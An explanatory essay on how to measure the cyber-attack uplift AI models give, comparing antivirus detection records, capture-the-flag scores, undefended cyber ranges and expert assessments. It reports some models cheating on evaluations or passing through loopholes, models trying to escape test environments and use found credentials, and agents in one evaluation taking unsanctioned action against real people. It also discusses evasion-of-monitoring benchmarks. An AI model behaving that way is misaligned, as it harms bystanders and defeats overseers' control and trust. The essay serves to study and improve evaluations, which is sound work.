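# Real-world defensive detection as a measure of how much AI helps attackers

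## Attack tools, defensive software and three ways to judge danger

Offensive uplift is how much more an attacker achieves with an AI model than without it. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body for companies that build the most capable models, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its report *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) found that almost all the thresholds for dangerous hacking ability in its members' safety policies concern uplift. Several require the uplift to be "significant" or "material". The Forum acknowledges that these words have no agreed definition, so each developer decides what they mean.

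Developers and government institutes make that decision mainly from hacking puzzles and the opinions of security specialists. Security companies have a different kind of evidence, records of whether their software caught a given attack tool on a real computer. Interpreting those records requires some knowledge of how the software works and what it doesn't log.

### Uplift is a difference between two outcomes

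The most direct way to measure uplift is to compare results on the same task with and without the model. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) did this for the UK's AI Security Institute in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*. Between September 2025 and January 2026, they gave 157 people hacking exercises and randomly assigned half of them AI tools. On the easiest of three attack chains (sequences of steps that make up a whole attack), the completion rate with AI was 18 percentage points higher among novices and 5 points higher among technically trained participants. Most of the estimates were statistically insignificant, and almost nobody finished the harder chains with or without AI.

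The 18 points were measured with the chatbots of 2025, and a measurement like this goes out of date quickly. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, later gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, using the models available in April 2026. Claude Code solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, from prompts that contained no real hacking knowledge.

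*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of uplift. A model provides capability uplift when it lets people carry out attacks they couldn't before, and throughput uplift when it lets them attack faster and on a larger scale.

A detection rate alone is weak evidence of uplift because it doesn't show how many files the attacker produces. Suppose an attacker writes two malicious files a week by hand, and antivirus software catches one. With a model, the attacker writes twenty a week, and the software catches eighteen. The detection rate has risen from 50% to 90%, but the number of files that get through has doubled. Measuring uplift requires comparing this result with what the same attacker would have managed against the same targets without the model, and a company monitoring its customers' machines has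 no control group for that comparison.

### One file, from arrival to record

Attack tooling means the programs and scripts that people use to break into, explore or damage computer systems. In its 2013 *Guide to Malware Incident Prevention and Handling for Desktops and Laptops*, NIST, the US standards institute, separates these tools from malware in the strict sense because a password cracker or network scanner does not infect anything by itself. Antivirus software looks for both, so the distinction rarely matters for detection records.

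In a hypothetical case, an employee opens an email attachment on an office laptop running Microsoft's security products. The attachment is a script that collects saved passwords. Other vendors' products differ in the details.

Antivirus software (AV) inspects files and blocks those it identifies as malicious. NIST recommends that it scan every file when the file is downloaded, opened or executed. The oldest check is signature detection, which recognises a file by features already known to be malicious. The simplest such feature is the file hash, a fingerprint computed from the file's exact contents, so changing a single character of a script changes its hash. When a script matches a signature, the software blocks or quarantines it and records the file, the signature and the machine. Signature detection works well against familiar malware but poorly against customised malware, which NIST was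 already warning about in 2013, years before language models could write it.

If nothing matches, the laptop runs its own small machine-learning models, and if these cannot classify the file, it sends a description of the file to the vendor. According to Microsoft's documentation of cloud protection for Defender Antivirus, this description can include several kinds of hash, the file's size and signer, the program that launched it, the address it came from, the operating system version and the machine's location. Records that security products send back from customers' machines and networks are called telemetry. Depending on how the check runs, the laptop either blocks the file until the vendor's verdict arrives or lets it open while the analysis continues.

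Sometimes the description is not enough, and the vendor's service requests the file itself. Whether it receives the file depends heavily on the customer's settings. By default, Defender sends only file types that rarely contain personal data and asks the user before sending others. An organisation can also refuse to send any files. Microsoft then still receives the detection metadata, which can include a script's hash, but not the script itself. Unless a copy turns up elsewhere, nobody can work out what the script did or how it was written.

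If the script gets past all of this and runs, the next defence is endpoint detection and response (EDR), software that records what programs do on a computer, raises alerts and can stop them. *Improving Detection of Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities and Incidents on Federal Government Systems* (Young, 2021), a White House budget office memorandum on installing EDR across US agencies, describes it as continuous monitoring combined with automated, rule-based response. EDR relies on behavioural detection, which recognises a threat by what it does when it runs. A script that reads the browser's stored passwords and then contacts an unfamiliar server looks suspicious whatever its hash. Modern antivirus products also do some of this, so the two kinds of software are no longer clearly distinct.

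According to Microsoft's overview of the EDR features in Defender for Endpoint, the sensor collects data on process activity, network activity, logins, and changes to files and the registry, where Windows keeps its settings. Microsoft stores this data for six months. If the activity looks suspicious enough, the product raises an alert, and it groups related alerts into one "incident" for a human analyst.

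The detection outcome, meaning what a defensive product did with a given tool, is therefore more than a yes or a no. MITRE, a US non-profit organisation, tests commercial products by staging imitations of real attacks, and its grades keep apart several things that everyday speech lumps together:

- The product has no data showing that the event happened.
- The product has telemetry of the event but does not know whether it is malicious, so it raises no alarm.
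- The product raises an alert, with more or less explanation of what the attacker is doing.
- The product blocks the action.

When defensive software records telemetry from an attack but raises no alert, the victim misses the attack, though an investigator can sometimes build an entire case from those traces months later.

Defensive software misses a lot. A laptop with no security product sends no data. Microsoft says that its sensor records only some repeated identical events and that the product isn't meant to log every operation. Some malware exists only in another program's memory, and *Enhancing Enterprise Network Security* (2023) points out that checking file hashes is of little use against it. The victim's antivirus software also can't detect tools that attackers run on their own computers, or advice they receive. In the trial by Aguirre and colleagues, novices gained most on the first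 questions of each chain, which the researchers attributed to "onboarding", meaning some basic skills and the motivation to carry on. Such coaching may be a large part of what a model gives a beginner, and it produces no file for security software to check.

The gap that matters most for AI is that none of the example fields in Microsoft's list shows whether a person or a model wrote the script. Someone has to establish that separately.

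### What each measure can tell

A capture-the-flag (CTF) task is a hacking puzzle that the player solves by retrieving a hidden string, the flag, from a deliberately vulnerable system. The score is the share of puzzles solved. In 2025, Rodriguez and colleagues tested an experimental version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 unpublished puzzles. It solved 11, including only one of the 12 rated hard. A CTF score shows whether a model can perform a technical task when it has been told the goal and nobody is trying to stop it. Cyber ranges, simulated networks for practising multi-step attacks, are more realistic, though the Frontier Model Forum notes that they too may contain no defenders. Sperisen and colleagues think CTF puzzles are close to saturation, the point at which models score too high for the test to distinguish between them. They want future tests to include people who can detect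 an attack and fight back.

In an expert assessment, security specialists test a model or review its output to judge how much harm an attacker could do with it. They can consider factors that no puzzle includes, such as the attacker's skill or the state of a typical company's defences. Their judgement is still a forecast, and they seldom find out whether it was right.

A detection outcome shows only what one product did with one tool on one machine. It covers only tools that somebody used or submitted for scanning, so it leaves out anything a new model could produce but has not yet produced. That is a serious limit for a developer deciding whether to release a model next month. This may be partly why the Forum does not include field detection among the five evaluation methods it describes (puzzles, ranges, benchmarks, expert red-teaming and controlled trials), although it does advise developers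 to revise their threat models in light of incident reports.

These measures can disagree without any of them being wrong. A model might solve every puzzle and write malware that alarms specialists, yet ordinary antivirus software might stop all of that malware on arrival. Conversely, a crude script might impress no expert but still go undetected by every antivirus product.

### The denominator

A detection rate is the number of files detected divided by the number of files presented. The number presented causes much more trouble than the number detected, though a writer still has to say whether an alert counts as a detection or only a block does.

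Suppose a model writes 100 malicious files, of which 40 cannot run. One company's product detects 30 of the 60 that work and misses the other 30. Victims later report six of the missed files to the company, which adds them to its records but never learns of the remaining 24. Then 70 slightly altered copies of one detected file start to circulate, each with its own hash, and the product detects them all.

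| Files counted as "presented" | Detected | Presented | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every file the model wrote | 30 | 100 | 30% |
| Files that run | 30 | 60 | 50% |
| Files in the company's records | 30 | 36 | 83% |
| Every distinct hash, after the copies appear | 100 | 170 | 59% |

All four rates are correct, and the product is equally good in every row. A headline could use any of them.

CrowdStrike, a large EDR vendor, claimed 100% detection across the 20 steps of MITRE's 2020 evaluation. In *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2024) reexamined the published results and found that the 20 steps consisted of 174 substeps. CrowdStrike's product recorded no data on 22 of them and raised no alarm on another 88, so it recorded 87% of the substeps and raised an alarm on 37%. Those products are now several generations old, but after MITRE (2025)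 released its latest round in December 2025, SecurityWeek reported that several vendors were again advertising 100% within particular categories.

The same care applies to three figures from recent work on AI and hacking: 3% from a study of 405 samples by the security company Palo Alto Networks, 39% from a study of 22,331 files by the security company Arctic Wolf, and 52% from the expert assessment of OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. They are shares of different things, so ranking them by size would be meaningless.

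### How far a detection outcome is ground truth

Ground truth is the observed fact against which researchers check an indirect measure. Puzzle scores and expert ratings are indirect because they stand in for what would happen if an attacker used the model against a defended target. A block on a customer's laptop leaves a dated record that the tool arrived and the product stopped it, which is a good reason to call it ground truth.

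The name also overstates what the record shows. The record establishes only the product's verdict, and products flag harmless files too. The problem is worse when researchers have no access to a vendor's telemetry and turn to VirusTotal, a public service that scans files and keeps the results. According to VirusTotal's *How it works*, the service uses more than 70 antivirus scanners and blocklist services, and anyone can submit a file. The result is a count of the engines that flagged the file, such as 34 out of 72 in an example from *MH-1M* (2025), which describes a collection of 1.34 million Android samples. VirusTotal gives no overall verdict on whether such a file is malicious. *Maat* (2020) explains that researchers choose a cut-off by intuition and treat the resulting labels as ground truth, and that a cut-off that works well today may stop working when VirusTotal changes its set of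 engines. Agreement between engines is also weaker evidence than it looks. *AndroTruth* (2025) warns that when several engines assign a file to the same wrong malware family, the tools that merge their labels may repeat the mistake.

A VirusTotal result is also a poor guide to what would have happened on the office laptop. VirusTotal (2012), reposting a complaint from 2007, objected to people using the service to compare antivirus products. It runs command-line versions of the engines, which may lack the desktop product's behavioural analysis, so it can understate protection. Virus Bulletin's *Low VirusTotal detection rates for new malware, do they matter?* (2015) likewise responded to researchers who publicise low scores for new malware that a low score does not mean the malware would be allowed to run. VirusTotal can also overstate protection. In a separate help page, it explains that vendors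 often supply it with specially tuned engines, with stronger heuristics or test signatures, which may catch files that the version on sale misses.

More careful labelling would fix some of this, but it would still not count files that every product misses and no victim reports. The invented example had 24 such files, all of them working. A defender would want to know about these first, and the company's figure of 83% leaves them out.

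## Puzzle scores and undefended networks in the UK institute's tests

Researchers who test a model in a laboratory can log every command it runs, so they don't lose sight of failures or misses in this way. But usually nobody is defending the target. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran tests in 2026 on Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced on 7 April, and they show what such results can and can't establish.

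### What a score of 73% means

Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, described grading CTF tasks with a string match between the model's answer and the flag. The model gets the same point whether it used one careful command or a thousand noisy ones, and it gets nothing if it stops one step short of the flag. To see how far a failed attempt got, researchers have to read the logs or score checkpoints. A string match also doesn't show whether the model followed the rules. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reported that every model AISI checked for this in July 2026 had tried to break the rules in some runs, from 7.8% for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4.

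AISI sorts its puzzles into four levels by how much experience a person would typically need to solve them. The top level, "expert", corresponds to ten years or more in security. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time at this level, averaged over five runs with a limit of 50 million tokens each (tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). No model could complete a task this hard before April 2025.

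That average doesn't show whether a model fails the same puzzles every time, which matters to an attacker. A model could score about 73% by always solving about three-quarters of the puzzles and never solving the rest, or by solving every puzzle on about three-quarters of its attempts. An attacker who can retry would much prefer the second model. The expert level is also small, with only eight of the 70 puzzles that AISI used to compare models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026.

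### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

Puzzles test skills in isolation, so AISI also builds cyber ranges. "The Last Ones" simulates a corporate network with about 20 machines on four subnets. The model starts with access to the network and has to steal data from a protected internal database. AISI divides the attack into 32 steps and estimates that it would take a human expert 20 hours. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the steps fall into nine milestones, which let researchers measure partial progress that a puzzle's flag doesn't capture.

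Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range. AISI reported that it finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The three complete runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps completed across all ten attempts, so the seven incomplete runs must have averaged about 18. In a real company, an intruder who got that far might already have done a lot of damage.

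These results also depend on how much computing the testers pay for. AISI stopped each run at 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still making progress near that limit. AISI later estimated that a run of that size cost about $85 with Opus 4.6. It expects that a larger budget would raise the scores, and an organised criminal group could afford to go well past the limit.

The other range, "Cooling Tower", simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Mythos Preview could not complete it in April. It got stuck in the ordinary office IT part, so the failure gave little information about its skill with industrial equipment.

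A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for a newer version of Mythos Preview. The newer version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, a range no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

Ten attempts is a small sample. A standard 95% confidence interval is about 11% to 60% for 3 successes in 10, and about 31% to 83% for 6 in 10. On its own, the rise from 3 to 6 could therefore be luck, but the completion of Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely. Either way, a buyer or regulator who had read only the April results would have had outdated information about a model whose name had not changed.

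### What follows when nobody is defending

AISI acknowledged that its ranges have no active defenders or defensive tooling, and that models face no penalty for actions that would set off a security alert. This means nobody investigates a strange login or disconnects a machine, and no antivirus or EDR products are running.

AISI concluded that Mythos Preview can attack at least small, weakly defended and vulnerable company networks on its own, once somebody has given it access and told it to attack. It said it could not tell whether the model could attack well-defended ones. Both conclusions are right, and the first deserves some weight because plenty of organisations have unpatched machines and nobody watching the alerts. An undefended test range is a fairly close model of their networks.

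For everybody else, the missing quantity is the chance of getting caught. If, for illustration, each of the 32 steps independently had a 5% chance of triggering an alert that somebody acts on, an attacker who took all of them would have an 81% chance of setting off at least one. At 1% per step, the total falls to 28%. Those are very different levels of danger, and tests on a range with no sensors can't show which is closer to the truth. Real steps aren't independent, and an alert may come too late to save the data, which are further reasons to measure detection directly.

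Counting the actions in an undefended run's logs that should have raised an alarm also doesn't give a reliable detection rate, because the model had no reason to be discreet. If alerts had carried a penalty, it might have behaved differently or failed sooner, and AISI's results don't show which.

Another gap between these scores and offensive uplift is that many attackers will not get the version of the model that was tested. AISI's *Incident Report* describes its cyber tests as "deliberately permissive", with some safety filters disabled, which is sensible for finding out what a model can do. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that these two products are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong cybersecurity safeguards, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. A range score obtained without safeguards measures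 the underlying model's capability, and how much of that capability reaches an attacker depends on how well the safeguards and the application process work.

### Developers attach the same caveat to their own scores

In November 2026, the AI company Reflection released Beam, its first open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test of Beam on 50 unpublished puzzles from Irregular, a security-testing company. Beam could use up to 1,000 commands per puzzle and got credit only for finding the exact flag, the hidden text that proves a puzzle has been solved. It solved 9 of the 14 easy puzzles and about half of the 21 medium ones, but failed the only expert one. The best two models in the comparison solved 31 of the 50.

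Reflection calls success at such puzzles "only a proxy for offensive capability" and points out that real operations run against active defenders. It also describes strong performance as "necessary but not sufficient evidence" of real-world uplift. It is hard to dispute that this evidence is insufficient, but less clear that it is necessary, because a model that fails every hard puzzle might still give novices the basic coaching that helped them most in the trial by Aguirre and colleagues.

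Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (11 May 2026) covers a fairly small open-weight model for programming. The model solved 10 of 40 public puzzles and 1 of 12 exploitation tasks that Meta wrote itself, and it fully compromised none of ten practice machines. Meta lists as a limitation that the tests lacked a realistic corporate environment with EDR telemetry and a defender's response, and says that such controls "materially affect both attack feasibility and observability". Observability here means how visible the attack is, which can be measured from detection records but not from captured flags.

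Meta's scoring rule makes an implicit assumption about defenders. It counts a puzzle as solved if the model succeeds in at least one of ten attempts, on the grounds that real attackers get more than one chance. The first Mythos Preview checkpoint, which succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts at The Last Ones, would get full marks under this rule. On an undefended network, the seven failures would waste only time and money, but on a monitored one they could alert the defenders before the attempt that would have worked. The rule still makes sense for an attacker who tries ten different companies and needs to get into only one, so the right scoring rule depends on which kind of attacker the evaluator has in mind.

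The caveat about defenders matters little for Reflection and Meta, because their models scored modestly. A model that can't break into an undefended network will rarely do better against the same network with defences, so an undefended test can support a claim that a model is weak, as long as the testers made a real effort to get the best out of it. These reports are more open to challenge on that effort. Meta gave its model only basic tools and 15 minutes per attempt, and Reflection acknowledges that a better harness, the software that connects the model to its tools, could raise Beam's score materially. Both companies also base their risk ratings partly on a comparison with other open-weight models, which can hold even if all the absolute scores are too low.

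This reasoning is much less reassuring for Mythos Preview. A model that scores high on an undefended test could be one that EDR would stop in minutes, one that a well-run security team would miss, or anything in between.

### When the leading models reach the ceiling

A test is saturated when the leading models all score near the maximum. It may still measure a real skill, but it can't show further progress.

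AISI's own puzzles are now nearly too easy to measure Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The institute tracks progress with a "time horizon", which is how long a human expert would need for the tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months. AISI had only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview then solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did the same with five of them.

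AISI got those results while limiting each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, a small fraction of what it allows on the ranges, so that it could compare new models with old ones. Without the limit, GPT-5.5 also solved the sixth task every time, and success rates were generally so high that AISI could not calculate a time horizon.

Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, from July 2026, reported the same problem elsewhere. It quoted Stanford's 2026 AI Index, according to which evaluations meant to stay challenging for years "are saturated in months". David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios that his company's agents had beaten every public hacking benchmark within four weeks, and called such benchmarks "useless". Armadin sells AI-run attack testing, so he has an interest in saying that the free alternatives don't work, but AISI's figures are consistent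 with his claim.

Puzzle tests no longer separate the frontier models, but they still separate weaker, open-weight models quite well. In Reflection's comparison, most models solved nearly all the easy puzzles, but each solved only one to six of the 14 hard ones, and just one model solved the expert puzzle.

Adding defenders makes a test harder by introducing an obstacle that attackers actually face. This is the best reason for an evaluator whose puzzles are saturated to use a defended range instead of writing harder puzzles. Harder puzzles would spread the scores out again, but they would not show whether anyone would notice the attack, and this is increasingly the question that remains once a model can do the technical work.

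AISI similarly argued in April that, without defences, its test environments would soon stop distinguishing between the most capable models. The Last Ones has since moved closer to that point. No model had finished the range before Mythos Preview. The blogger onyxdigital reports in *It was in the system card* that Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, which describes the model's tests, gives AISI's result on the range as 8 of 10.

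### Why evaluators keep using puzzles

Puzzles have practical advantages that field records and realistic networks can't easily match. Ghanem explained that AISI often has only a short time with a new model before its release, and that automatic grading lets the institute learn as much as possible in that time. Puzzles from public competitions also come with a human baseline, because hundreds of people have already tried them. But players post their solutions online, and a model may have seen them in training, so AISI and Irregular both write their own puzzles.

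A fixed set of puzzles also lets AISI compare models over time. It has run its easier tasks on models from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Mythos Preview, a span of more than three years. In July 2026, AISI used its puzzles to estimate how far open-weight models trail closed ones. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier. Defenders can use that interval to prepare for open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw once people have downloaded them.

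Detection records arrive too late to inform a decision to release a model. If the model is open-weight, a late warning can help defenders, but no one can reverse the release.

A defended range avoids the delay, because developers can run it before release, but it would lose some of the comparability. Security vendors update their products constantly, so a model tested in October would face different software from one tested in April. If testers froze the software to keep the comparison fair, they would gradually end up testing against defences that nobody uses any more. Human defenders add further variation because they don't always respond in the same way. Evaluators probably need both stable puzzles, to screen models and follow trends, and defended networks, to judge whether a capable model's attacks would succeed against a prepared target.

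### Defended ranges up to December 2026

Some researchers have already built ranges with active defenders. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (April 2026) tests an AI attacker on the same networks with and without AI agents defending them. Because the network stays the same, a difference in the attacker's success shows what the defenders contributed. This is the logic of an uplift trial, with the presence of a defender as the variable. The design includes several defensive strategies of increasing sophistication and some unpublished scenarios from a company that supplies ranges to military and government customers. Because the defenders are AI agents, the comparison can't isolate what a commercial EDR product would have caught.

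*AgentCyberRange* (June 2026) comes closer to testing AI systems against ordinary security software. Its tests include defences on individual machines, and the AI systems had some success against them. It therefore recommends that developers include realistic range tests in their release decisions. It also cautions that its success rates may be off. Longer budgets and better tools could raise them, technical failures and refusals could lower them, and the scoring may miss attacks that succeed by an unexpected route.

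AISI has been planning ranges with defensive tools since at least February 2025, when Ghanem described them in a talk. He said that a model's ability to avoid getting caught by a monitoring system was probably the first thing he would want to check. In April 2026, AISI said its future work would include ranges with active monitoring, EDR and real-time incident response, and in May it again said it was adding active defences. In July, it reported that its ranges still had no defenders, defensive tools or penalties for alerts. AISI also tested models that month on a staging copy of its own cloud platform, but this was a search for faults in a working system, not a range. As of late November, none of the titles or summaries on AISI's blog announced results from a defended range, though the institute may have unpublished results.

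Developers still emphasize tests of technical skill. Anthropic names four cyber evaluations in the executive summary of its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and all four concern finding or exploiting software flaws.

Ghanem said good ranges are scarce because building one takes people who can set up realistic networks, firewalls, several operating systems and working monitoring, and most people with those skills are busy defending real networks. He thought that was probably a good thing. More capable models add another difficulty, because a realistic environment is only safe if the model stays inside it. Slater told Axios that his company had seen models try to break out of their test environments and use credentials they found there. In July 2026, during what AISI called a routine cyber evaluation, its agents took unsanctioned action against real people and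 organisations. The institute's security team discovered this when it noticed unusual data transfers from its research systems.

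## Expert assessment and the critical rating of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), released with the model on 3 September, reports that the company retired its own CTF test, a set of hacking puzzles, because its models had saturated it. OpenAI turned to harder automated tests and to security specialists, and concluded that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Critical is the highest level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the policy that determines which safeguards a model needs during development and before release.

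### What "Critical" means

By 7 August, internal tests and expert assessments had convinced OpenAI that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and continued testing. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September, two days before the release.

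A model counts as Critical if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can develop "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" in many hardened, critical systems without human help. A zero-day exploit is a program that takes advantage of a software flaw the maker doesn't know about and so hasn't patched. The second condition is that, given only a general goal, the model can plan and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets".

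Neither condition mentions detection. This makes sense for exploits, because a model can find a flaw and write an exploit on the attacker's own computer, where no victim's security software is running. For whole attacks, the omission makes it unclear whether the attacker must get past detection. If "hardened" describes a well-defended company, the condition covers detection implicitly, because such a company normally has EDR and people who read the alerts, and an attacker they stop halfway has not carried out the attack end to end. But "hardened" can also mean only that software is up to date and has its built-in protections switched on, which seems to be how OpenAI uses the word for the browser and operating system in its tests.

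The wording also concerns what the model can do alone. Neither condition mentions uplift, whereas almost all the thresholds in the Frontier Model Forum's report do.

OpenAI does not state which condition Astra met. Its summary is that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance, which closely matches the condition on exploits. If OpenAI based the rating on that condition, even complete detection records could not have changed it. They could still have changed the estimate of how much damage a criminal with access to Astra would do.

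### What the benchmarks established

OpenAI used four public and two internal benchmarks. ExploitBench asks a model to turn 41 known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into exploits, and Astra scored 100%. OpenAI suspected the score was too high because Astra might have learned about the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different known flaw and exploited that instead. OpenAI then built a new version from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two zero-days during the test.

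Astra also did much better than Sol on other tests. In a test of reverse engineering, which means working out how a program works without its source code, Astra solved 99.2% of 262 problems within four attempts, compared with 68.7% for Sol. In a test on software resembling OpenAI's internal systems, Astra broke into 10 of 22 targets, while Sol broke into one.

These scores don't by themselves put Astra over the threshold. OpenAI published an indicative pass mark for each of its current biology tests of Critical ability but none for cybersecurity, so somebody had to judge whether the scores matched the threshold's wording. Several of the benchmarks also start from a flaw that a person has already found, which makes them easier than the task the threshold describes. OpenAI mentions no defenders in any of the six benchmarks, so the scores provide no evidence about whether anyone would have noticed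 the attack.

### What OpenAI's experts examined

OpenAI's own specialists supervised the tests that came closest to the threshold's wording. Astra had to find unknown flaws in widely used, hardened software and use them to break in. The targets included a browser and an operating system's kernel, the core program that controls the rest of the machine. Astra had the source code, common research tools, web access and up to 64 helper agents. The specialists could intervene for safety and check the results, but OpenAI barred them from contributing ideas or steering the research.

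Astra produced a working browser exploit after 29 hours. The specialists then found that the test build lacked some of the protections in the public release, so they asked Astra to adapt its exploit to it, which took another 12 hours. On the operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user's permissions to full control within 12 hours. OpenAI has withheld the names of both products while the makers fix the flaws.

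The expert assessment was closer to an experiment refereed by experts than to a panel giving opinions. Whether an exploit works is a matter of fact, but deciding whether the target was realistic took expert judgement. There, the experts caught a problem that an automatic grader would probably have missed.

OpenAI then had to judge whether breaking into a browser and a kernel demonstrated an ability across "many" critical systems. Two examples are limited evidence for such a broad claim, but browsers and kernels are among the most heavily defended programs in common use, and a flaw in either affects a huge number of machines. OpenAI does not set out this reasoning, or report how many specialists took part or whether any of them disagreed.

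### Irregular's three scores

OpenAI also had Astra tested by Irregular, the company that supplied the puzzles for Reflection's model. Irregular's work included 22 short exercises called Atomic Challenges, which are the part most relevant to detection. The table combines average success rates from two Irregular reports, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* and the earlier *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*.

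| Area | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol, earlier report | GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra report | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network attack simulation | 100% | 98% | 94% | 100% |
| Vulnerability research and exploitation | 92% | 91% | 85% | 100% |
| Evasion | 54% | 56% | 51% | 52% |

Evasion exercises require the model to complete a task while avoiding detection by what Irregular calls "existing security and monitoring tools". In a 2025 description of its testing platform, Irregular gave EDR as an example of such a tool. Irregular named no product in either place, so it is unclear whether the exercises include the commercial software that companies run.

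According to the 2025 description, a run succeeds if a hidden flag appears in the model's commands or output, as in a CTF puzzle. Specialists designed the exercises, but the 52% is an average success rate, not a specialist's estimate of how often Astra would escape notice or the share of attacks that an antivirus product missed. A run could fail because the monitoring tool caught the model or because the model couldn't do the underlying task.

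The one-point difference between Astra and Sol is not meaningful on a test this small. If Irregular weights the exercises equally, going from never solving one evasion exercise to always solving it would raise the average by at least five points. Sol's score also differs by five points between the two reports, and Irregular does not explain why.

Astra solved 20 of the 22 exercises at least once. The two it never solved must be evasion exercises, because it succeeded on every attempt in the other two areas. Three successive models have scored slightly above 50% on evasion while the other scores reached 100%. At least on these few exercises, the models have improved at breaking in without improving at staying hidden.

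Irregular's larger test, FrontierCyber, uses real phones, databases and other current products with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and Sol solved 34. Neither solved any of the seven in "Elite", the top difficulty band. On a third test, of long, multi-stage attacks, Astra's average success rate was 59% and Sol's was 27%. Irregular concluded that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets".

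Irregular's *FrontierCyber* provides little information about detection. Irregular says the products keep defences that make it harder to break in, such as authentication, network boundaries and sandboxes, which confine a program so that it can't affect the rest of the machine. The company mentions alerts and monitoring only as possible additions to future challenges.

### How both readings can hold

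OpenAI reported that Astra had broken into a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, while Irregular reported no success against fully hardened targets. These findings are compatible, partly because the two teams tested under different conditions. OpenAI's specialists gave Astra web access and let it work on the browser for 41 hours in total. Irregular's test environments had no public internet access. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) had already argued that a result obtained with limited resources may be only a lower bound. It cited AISI's ranges, where raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%.

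The targets differed too. In one of Irregular's browser challenges, Astra found a previously unknown flaw and ran its own code, but the testers had switched off the browser's content sandbox. Irregular notes that an attacker would normally need a second exploit to escape it. In OpenAI's test, Astra did escape the sandbox. One such demonstration is enough to show that the model can do it, even if it fails in other tests.

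The threshold requires more than a single demonstration, because it refers to "many" hardened systems. Irregular's 86 solved challenges can count as support for OpenAI's rating if "hardened" includes the normal defences of a current phone or database. If the word covers only the best-protected configurations, the only support is OpenAI's own examples. Even under the broader definition, 86 challenges don't amount to 86 zero-days, because some FrontierCyber challenges allow the model to exploit a known flaw and several may involve the same product.

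The evidence is weaker still for the condition on whole attacks. Astra did well on Irregular's long scenarios, but neither company reports that it carried out a complete attack on a hardened organisation. OpenAI's threat model for Astra's safeguards covers whether the model makes it easier to "sustain an intrusion". Sustaining an intrusion depends heavily on whether defenders notice the intruder, and the evasion score is the only result in the cybersecurity assessment that bears directly on detection.

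The rating still seems reasonable because wrongly rating Astra Critical would do much less harm than wrongly rating it lower. If Astra is not Critical, the extra safeguards sometimes cause delays and interrupt legitimate work, as OpenAI warned they would. If it is Critical, a lower rating could have led OpenAI to release it with protections that were too weak. For a defender deciding what to buy or whom to hire, the rating is a good reason to install patches faster, but it does not show whether existing monitoring would catch an attacker who uses Astra.

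### Expert judgement as a measure

Experts are most useful where an automatic score can be technically correct but misleading. The protections missing from the browser's test build are one example, and the playbook gives another from METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could handle tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had passed some tests by exploiting loopholes, and discounting those successes reduced the estimate to about six hours.

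Experts can also agree closely when they judge something that has already happened. In *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), two specialists separately rated the severity of 128 security findings on a five-level scale and gave the same rating to 115. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement. This suggests that the result would not have changed much with a different pair of specialists, though it does not prove that the ratings are right.

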